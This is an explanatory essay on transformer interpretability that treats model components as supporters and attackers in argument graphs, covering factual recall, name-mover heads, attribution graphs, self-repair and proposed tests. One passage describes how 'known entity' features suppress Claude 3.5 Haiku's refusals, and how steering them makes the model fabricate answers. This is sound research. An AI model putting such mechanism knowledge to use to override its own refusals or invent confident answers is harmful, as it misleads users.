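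Researchers often compare two answers by subtracting one logit from the other. The standard formula that turns logits into probabilities then gives:

P(Mary) / (P(Mary) + P(John)) = φ(logit(Mary) − logit(John))

This is Potyka's logistic rule for the argument "Mary rather than John", with a base score of 0.5 and the model's components as parents. With s fixed, balance and monotonicity hold at this step for weighted strengths. But they would also hold with random weights, as they do in Potyka's networks. Researchers have to find out whether the terms in the sum correspond to anything we would recognise as evidence.

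### Two clues to one fact

The prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" contains two clues, the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (country of). *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how the language model Pythia-2.8b combines them. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of many words that fit the relation.

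Some invented numbers show why adding these contributions can be enough:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither source alone ranks Italy first, but their sum does. Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if several different components each contribute positively to the right answer and reinforce one another, even if some of those components alone would favour another answer.

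To sort the heads, they split each head's contribution by source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. On average, a subject head gets more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation, and the reverse is true of a relation head. Subject heads respond to the subject regardless of the question. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads hardly depend on the subject, and patching the top few did not reduce performance on average. Preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

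The two kinds of head draw on different parts of the prompt, but the evidence from the subject and the relation isn't fully independent. Earlier layers copy some information about the subject to the relation tokens before the mixed heads attend to them. Part of what looks like evidence from the relation is therefore evidence from the subject, counted again.

The dataset is small and handwritten, and it includes only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. The definition of additivity also covers only positive contributions, so the study is better evidence about how supporters combine than about how attackers do. Brief checks on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia found similar mechanisms.

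### Heads that lower the right answer

The best-known early example of attackers comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" with the correct name, here "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. In a single prompt, a difference of that size gives the correct name 97 per cent of the two names' combined probability.

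They traced the task to 26 heads in seven groups. To find the heads that act directly on the answer, they replaced each head's output, one at a time, with the output it gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only through paths that bypass the other heads. For three heads, this greatly reduced the difference between the two names' logits. These "name movers" attend mostly to the correct name and copy it to the output.

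The replacement caused a large *rise* for two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer). These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. In an argument graph, they would attack the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads might limit the damage from confident mistakes.

The sum leaves out some of what works against "John". Four more heads reduce the name movers' attention to that name, which affects which name gets copied. These heads don't themselves subtract anything from the logit for "John", so direct logit attribution doesn't identify them as attackers.

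Measuring only the difference between the two names' scores hides some components. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a component that raises both scores equally adds nothing to the difference, although it helps the model to answer with a name at all. The choice of comparison probably also explains why reported success rates differ. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other token.

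In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined what one of the attackers, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. They sampled completions from the 5 per cent that the head affected most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted this pattern.

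They also calculated from the weights what the head would do in simplified conditions:

- for 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most
- for 95.72 per cent, a prediction of a token makes the head attend to that same token more than to any other

Finally, they removed everything else the head does. The stripped-down head could only lower the scores of tokens it attended to, and only if the model was already predicting them strongly. It kept 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. These numbers describe one head in a small model, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

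Their account changes how we should label the head, because the head attacks the right answer on the names task but mostly attacks mistaken repetitions on ordinary text, which improves the model's predictions. The head's strength also depends on the components it opposes. In the names task, a name mover in layer 9 supports "Mary" directly but also strengthens head 10.7, which attacks "Mary". The earlier example has the same structure, since a public holiday both encourages Ana to cycle and weakens one of her other reasons. Ablating the name movers therefore also weakens their attackers, which is one of several ways the model compensates for the loss.

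### How attribution graphs work

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace earlier steps with an attribution graph, which shows how a model's inner parts raise and lower one another's activations on a single prompt. They demonstrated the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the MLP layers. The transcoder consists of features, which are artificial neurons that are mostly off and often respond to a recognisable concept. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest transcoder trained for that model, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts.

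They then correct the imitation for the prompt that they want to explain:

- "error nodes" supply whatever the transcoder got wrong
- attention patterns stay as they were in the original model
- the numbers that normalisation divides by also stay fixed

With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It also makes the connections between features linear. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is:

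edge = source's activation × weight

The weight covers all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads that don't pass through another feature. A target adds up its incoming edges and passes on the total if it exceeds a threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. For example, incoming edges of 4, 1 and −3 give a total of 2. Since activations are never negative, a positive edge works as a support and a negative edge as an attack. (The paper's formula for the total adds the weights alone, but its text and its definition of an edge require the products.)

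The researchers then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues chose a linear design, so adding a supporter raises a feature's total by construction, which is not evidence about the original model. The evidence comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results are generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

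One of their graphs, for the 18-layer model, supports the additive account of factual recall with a different method. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to several sports, including basketball and football. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which support "basketball" and attack "football". Suppressing the start of either path affected the answer strongly but the other path much less.

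Researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they favour 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other models. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version, reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method and that the open-source library supports Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. These are all much smaller than today's leading models.

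The first attribution graphs can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, because they take the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover how heads compute these patterns.

### How a familiar name blocks a refusal

The clearest case of one feature opposing another comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him, as he is not a known sports figure. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

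In the chat, features about sport support naming a sport, while competing "can't answer" features support an apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant support the "can't answer" features, so refusing is the default. Features for unfamiliar names also support the "can't answer" features.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These weaken or switch off the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". In argument terms, "this is a familiar name" attacks "I can't answer", which would otherwise block the answer.

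The same mechanism can explain a mistake. The model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers suggest that recognising the name suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

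They tested this account by changing the features:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Still doesn't refuse |
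| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | Eventually refuses |

Four of the five results fit the signs of the edges well. The third was unexpected but doesn't violate monotonicity. "Unknown name" supports "can't answer", so activating it should not weaken the refusal. However, a supporter may be too weak to change the final answer.

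These experiments are evidence that the attacks and supports exist in the network itself. However, the researchers needed changes that were quite large compared with the features' normal activations, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The results therefore support the direction of the edges more strongly for large changes than for the small differences between ordinary prompts.

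Lindsey and colleagues make the changes by holding activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph's prediction. They therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's output, which doesn't have this problem.

An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), provides independent support. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that separate known from unknown entities. Steering the model along these directions could make it refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but the directions also affected refusals in its chat version, which suggests that later training reused an existing mechanism.

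That study explains the directions differently, though, as disrupting the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the final token. This kind of attack stops supporting evidence from reaching the final token, which a graph with fixed attention patterns can't show. The two accounts may describe parts of the same process.

The Haiku cases are also successes that the researchers selected. They say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming that most of the model works this way.

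### Head, feature or neuron?

How we divide the model into parts changes which supporters and attackers an answer has, but not their total contribution to its logit. Suppose two neurons in an MLP layer contribute 4 and −3 to the logit for "Mary", and the others contribute nothing. If we treat each neuron as an argument, "Mary" has one supporter and one attacker. If we treat the whole layer as one argument, "Mary" has a single supporter with a contribution of 1.

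Heads are convenient as nodes because there are few of them, but one head can have many functions. A mixed head adds one piece of evidence from the subject and another from the relation. Head 10.7 attacks "love" in one text and "Adobe" in another, so a single node for such a head would need a new label for every text.

Features are often easier to label, but they belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Error nodes represent the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's on each prompt, but they have no incoming edges and the researchers can't interpret them, so some of the evidence in every attribution graph is unexplained.

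Neurons are parts of the model itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron's output as its activation times one fixed vector. With s fixed, the weight of a neuron's direct edge to a given logit is therefore the same in every text, much as in Potyka's translation.

For several years, many researchers thought neurons were too confusing to use in this way. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually explained by superposition, where a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread the concepts across them. This difficulty was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

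Researchers have recently begun to revise that view. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

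Treating each pole as an argument would also remove the negative strengths that make tanh neurons break balance and monotony. A neuron whose output vector is w becomes one argument that adds w and another that adds −w. Neither argument can have a negative strength, and the sign of each one's direct effect on a given logit never changes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time.

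This is useful for an argument graph, where a node's label should describe the claim it supports. The work also extends the earlier findings on factual recall. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of them represent concepts related to that fact.

Even if each neuron is easy to label, a graph of them may be too large to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in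 the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

A graph for one behaviour can be much smaller, because it doesn't have to preserve the model's other predictions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits of neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work that could help AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

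## Where does a transformer's arithmetic break the axioms?

A logit is a sum of contributions only if the attention weights and the normalisation factor are held fixed. In practice, both depend on the input, as do the gates in most modern MLP layers. Any of the three can cause a supporter to lower the strength of the argument it supports.

### Attention weights add up to 1

An attention head gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values:

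weight of token i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of each token)

Suppose a head attends to a single token whose value is 1 in favour of "Mary", so it outputs 1. Adding a second token with the same score and a value of 0.2 gives each token half the weight, and the head outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second token is a supporter because its value and weight are both positive, yet adding it lowered the output from 1 to 0.6, which violates monotonicity. If the second token's value were 0, the output would drop to 0.5, which would violate neutrality.

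Raising a token's value is consistent with the axioms. For example, raising the second token's value from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the output from 0.6 to 0.75. Raising its score can break the axioms, because the tokens share a fixed amount of weight. If the second token's value stays at 0.2 and its score rises until it has three quarters of the weight, the output falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Competition for attention weight can also hide a supporter's effect. If two tokens both have value 1, the head outputs 1, and removing either token leaves the output at 1 because the removed token's weight shifts to the other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this kind of effect "attention self-repair" and reduces it by making the weights more even before computing gradients.

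### Dividing by the size of the stream

Normalisation divides every entry of the residual stream by s, the root mean square of the entries. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and the answer depends only on the first entry after normalisation. Here s is 2.12, so the first entry becomes 3 / 2.12 = 1.41. Another component then adds (0, 4), which doesn't change the first entry before normalisation. But the stream is now (3, 4), so s rises to 3.54 and the normalised first entry falls to 0.85. If this entry is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the probability of "Mary" rather than "John" drops from 80 to 70 per cent.

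Neutrality for weighted strengths requires an edge of weight 0 to have no effect, but here it has one. If we leave the edge out, the graph violates directionality instead. Monotonicity also fails, because a component that adds (0.5, 4) supports the answer but lowers the first entry from 1.41 to 0.93.

This happens in real models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for ablating a head when no later head or MLP layer can react. If s is the normalisation factor before the ablation and s′ the factor after it, then:

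change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2, and removing it shrinks the stream so that s/s′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.1. Removing a supporter raises the logit here because the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number.

They found the same thing with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had supported that token. Only normalisation could have caused this, since no other part of the model comes after the head. They also tested another head in that layer on the 2 per cent of tokens it supported most. The normalisation factor shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on 91 per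 cent when they replaced it with the head's output from an unrelated text.

Normalisation can either worsen or soften the effect of a deletion. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), setting four selected entries to zero before certain attention layers cut a 340-million-parameter model's average score on four tasks from 28.9 to 4.5 per cent. With the normalisation factor frozen, the score fell only to 15.2 per cent, so letting the factor change made the damage worse. In a larger model, letting the factor change reduced the damage. The score after deletion was 28.9 per cent with normal scaling and 22.3 per cent with the factor frozen.

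### Gates multiply

Each neuron in the MLP layers of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, write the activation as:

activation = f(g) × u

The function f is near 0 when g is very negative and near g when g is large. In three of the four models it is SiLU, which multiplies g by φ(g). The activations for a few values are:

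| | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 2 | 1.46 | 3.52 |
| u = −2 | −1.46 | −3.52 |

A component that raises g strengthens the neuron when u is positive and weakens it when u is negative. The connection and its weight are the same in both cases, so neither "support" nor "attack" fits every input, and monotonicity fails under either label.

Splitting the neuron into a positive and a negative pole, as Cammarata does, mostly fixes the problem on individual edges. While g is positive, raising it never lowers either pole, so the component supports both. But the poles have opposite effects on the answer, so whether the component helps or harms the answer still depends on u. As in the XOR network, the reversal now occurs across a pair of paths instead of on a single edge.

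Attention also multiplies signals. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization* lists the product of queries and keys, which gives the attention scores, and the product of attention weights and values, along with the gates.

### Direct and total effects

Removing a supporter can also change very little when every edge in the graph behaves exactly as its label says. Suppose A supports C, and also attacks B, which supports C. We can use plain addition and give A a base score of 1, B 0.8 and C 0. The attack on B has weight 0.7 and both supports have weight 1:

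| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A removed, B held at its old value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A removed, B free to react | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The direct effect of A on C is 1, the difference between the first two rows. Its total effect is only 0.3, the difference between the first row and the last, because B offsets most of the loss. If B's support had weight 1.5, removing A would raise C from 1.15 to 1.2.

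None of this breaks an axiom, because two of C's supporters changed at once, as with the public holiday and Ana's packed trains. But a graph that leaves out B or the attack on B is misleading, because someone who sees only the edge from A to C will expect removing A to weaken C a lot.

A different graph gives the same two effects. Suppose A supports C with weight 1 and N with weight 0.7, and N attacks C with weight 1. With base scores of 0 for N and C, C ends at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when A is present and at 0 when A is removed. A's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0.3. The total effect is smaller here because removing A also weakens N, an attacker that depends on A, not because a backup takes over. Rushing and Nanda call this weakening "anti-erasure".

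*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows both patterns in diagrams with edges for "increases" and "inhibits", so the diagrams are already close to argument graphs.

### How much do models repair?

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by swapping in its output from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the model had ranked first. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also break later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

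Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they ran a million tokens. They define self-repair as:

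self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating the head raised the logit.

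In many layers, normalisation alone compensated for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though the paper also describes this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. A few MLP neurons often compensated for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the repairing neurons differed between prompts, so one fixed edge from a head to its backup would often be wrong.

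### The backup heads

The best-studied case is the names task in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5 per cent. They then selected the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong one.

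Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the general explanation for the backups, because the Chinchilla model showed self-repair without having been trained with it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the cause.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups take over when the name movers are removed. The margin between the names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together, a ratio that would be 1 if contributions were additive.

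The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This took away a further 0.57 of the margin, which is good evidence for the path through B in the small graph above. Normalisation played only a minor part here, since freezing the normalisation factors left the backups with about 80 per cent of their growth in importance.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are active all along, although the word "backup" suggests they start only when something fails. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the answer. They then turned this signal down in steps, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite statement. A component that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat and then rise, whereas one that always pushes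 against the signal should respond linearly.

Of 81 later directions (neurons and similar units), 68 had a reliable slope. Among those, 52 pushed against the signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of a direction's range. This is encouraging for an argument graph, because an edge can represent a steady attack. However, the researchers chose directions whose output visibly concerned truth or falsity, and they studied only one task.

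They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests. However, the interventions differ, because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

Layers often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Doubling a layer's contribution increased the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion. A middle layer's contribution therefore overstates how much of its output lasts. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions,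 so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

### A separate graph for each input

We can preserve some of the axioms by drawing a separate graph for each prompt instead of one for the whole model. If we hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at the values they took on that prompt, the remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants. Balance and monotonicity then hold for weighted strengths, as they do in attribution graphs.

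This does not reduce accuracy on the prompt itself. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models and reproduces their output vectors almost exactly. Such a graph correctly shows which parts added to a logit and which subtracted from it for that prompt.

It is less reliable about what would happen after a change. At x = 3 we can write x² as 3 × x, which gives exactly 9. If x rises to 4, this version predicts 12, but the right answer is 16. It is wrong even for tiny changes, because its slope is 3 and the slope of x² at that point is 6. Freezing the parts of a transformer has the same drawback, as the earlier examples show:

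| Change | Output before | Frozen graph predicts | Model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the token with value 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove the component that adds (0, 4) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| Raise g from 1 to 2, with u = 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 3.52 |

In the first row, the frozen graph predicts the wrong direction of change. In the other two rows it predicts no change, because the component acts only through a quantity that the graph holds constant.

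A graph drawn from one run can also miss a backup component. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, even though only the backup matters once the main component is removed. No score based on those quantities can distinguish them.

In practice, far more components contribute to a prediction than are needed for it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counts how many of a model's 46,080 components carry 90 per cent of a prediction's logit. The median is 53, but removing components shows that the model needs 13 of them, and eight are enough to produce the same token. A graph with 53 supporters could therefore record the sum correctly even though most of those supporters aren't needed.

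### How often do interactions matter?

Additive graphs do predict some interventions well. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses one linear graph to score how strongly each component influences later attention heads and MLP layers. The researchers then cut these connections, one component at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation within a layer between a component's score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across models with at least 160 million parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

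This is strong evidence that such scores can pick out the important components. But the experiment ranked single cuts by the size of the damage, so it doesn't show whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right for a particular answer, or what happens when two components change together. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a more direct method, COAR, which estimates how a given prediction would change if each component were altered.

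Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the interactions themselves. They took pairs of prompts and tested each attention head in two ways:

- run the normal prompt, but replace the head's output with its output on the other prompt, and see how far the right answer's lead falls
- run the other prompt, but insert the head's output from the normal prompt, and see how far the lead rises

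If a head contributes the same amount regardless of what the rest of the model does, the two results are equal. Any difference between them comes from the head's interaction with the rest of the model. For head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, the lead fell by 0.29 in the first test but rose by 2.58 in the second. The head has a large effect on its own, but the rest of the intact model makes it nearly redundant.

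The two tests also ranked the heads differently, depending on how much the prompts differed:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
| Names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

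Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and that its possible size grows with the size of the change. So an additive graph should do better on small changes, provided its edges come from the model's true slopes. Freezing attention, normalisation and gates doesn't give those slopes.

They also warn that a common kind of test case makes additivity seem to hold better than it does. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the right explanation is known in advance. Of the 129 programs examined, 99 had practically no interaction.

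Interaction alone doesn't break monotonicity. If an answer needs both of two supporters, or if either one is enough, their contributions aren't additive, but an extra supporter still never weakens the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds both patterns, which it calls AND and OR gates, in the names circuit, along with additive "ADDER" gates. The ADDER gates typically combine early layers with much later ones, while the OR gates usually join parts that are close together.

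Changes of sign are more serious for a graph that gives each head one fixed edge to the answer. Head 11.2, one of the backups, lowers the right name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. The heads outside the 26-head circuit change in the opposite direction as a group, adding 1.44 to the lead when the circuit is intact and subtracting 1.08 when it is ablated. As a result, ablating all 144 heads lowers the lead by less than ablating the 26 alone (3.68 against 4.75).

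## How can the axioms be turned into tests that a surrogate could fail?

A transformer can break all three axioms, but that doesn't settle whether a particular argument graph is wrong about a particular network. The violations may be rare, or too small to matter on the inputs people care about. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Each axiom suggests a different change:

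| Axiom | Change to the network | Prediction from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Replace all of a node's parents with neutral values at once | The node returns to its base score, so it falls if its supporters outweighed its attackers and rises if they were outweighed |
| Monotonicity | Raise or lower one parent and hold the others fixed | The node never moves against the sign of the edge |
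| Directionality | Change a node that has no path to the target | The target stays where it is |

Before running any of these tests, whoever builds the graph has to specify which part of the network each argument stands for, how to measure its strength there, and how to change it. This is difficult for merged neurons. Suppose a SpArX group contains two neurons whose weights into the next neuron are 2 and −1. Raising both neurons by 1 raises the group's average by 1 and the next neuron's input by 1. Raising only the second neuron by 2 also raises the average by 1 but lowers the next neuron's input by 2, so whether the edge passes depends on how we raise the group.

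### Balance

Suppose a graph gives an argument a base score of 0.5 and a final strength of 0.7. If replacing all its parents lowers the network's reading from 0.7 to 0.5, the graph is exactly right. If the reading falls to 0.6, the direction is right but the base score is off by 0.1. If it rises to 0.85, the parents were lowering the node's reading, so the graph fails.

The results are the share of nodes that move in the predicted direction and the average error in the base score. When neither a node's attackers nor its supporters are stronger in the pairing sense, balance doesn't predict a direction, but we can still get a prediction from the graph's own semantics by comparing the node's final strength with its base score.

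It matters that the parents go all at once. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, removed three connections from GPT-2 while it did the names task. Without any one of them, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, but without any two it fell to about 31 per cent. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. (The size of the drop is odd, because the three connections form a single chain, and cutting one link should already break it.)

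The meaning of the base score depends on the value used to replace a parent's output. Suppose a parent has weight 1 and outputs 3 on this prompt, but 4 on average across prompts. Replacing its output with 0 lowers the target's input by 3, so the parent looks like a supporter. Replacing it with the average raises the target's input by 1, so the parent looks like an attacker. Both results are correct because the first compares the parent's output with zero and the second compares it with the parent's average output.

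Potyka's translation uses 0, so a graph built that way should be tested with 0. But in a transformer, zeros can put later parts into states they never normally reach. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026), a study of edge removal in a forecasting network, therefore includes tests that replace values with the mean. A third choice is to use the value from another prompt, so that each part at least takes a value it would produce. Before seeing any results, authors should pick the value that matches their base scores, and they should also report results for the other two.

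### Monotonicity

We change one parent, keep the target's other parents at their old values, and see whether the target rises or falls. We keep the other parents fixed because the axiom concerns one parent at a time, as the example of Ana's public holiday showed. We let everything outside the graph change in response, because an edge has to represent every route from the parent to the target that bypasses the other arguments.

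Tests that borrow values from other inputs can miss a wrong sign in the graph. In the loan network where income and postcode rating are always equal, copying both from another applicant changes them together, and the graph's prediction is correct. We have to raise income alone to expose the error.

Averages can also hide failures. In the XOR network, the two opposite effects of switching on x₀ average to 0, which looks like no connection. A better test counts, for each edge, the inputs on which its effect has the right sign, has the wrong sign or is too small to measure. One clear wrong sign refutes the claim that extra support never weakens the argument. A graph whose signs hold on 95 per cent of inputs may still be useful, provided it is presented as holding only that often.

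The size of the change matters too, since a GELU neuron's output first falls and then rises as its input grows. Testing several step sizes in both directions would catch this.

### Directionality

The last test checks for edges missing from the graph. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a suitable definition, in which Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes X. A single positive result can therefore prove that an edge is missing, but no number of null results can rule this out, because another setting might have shown an effect.

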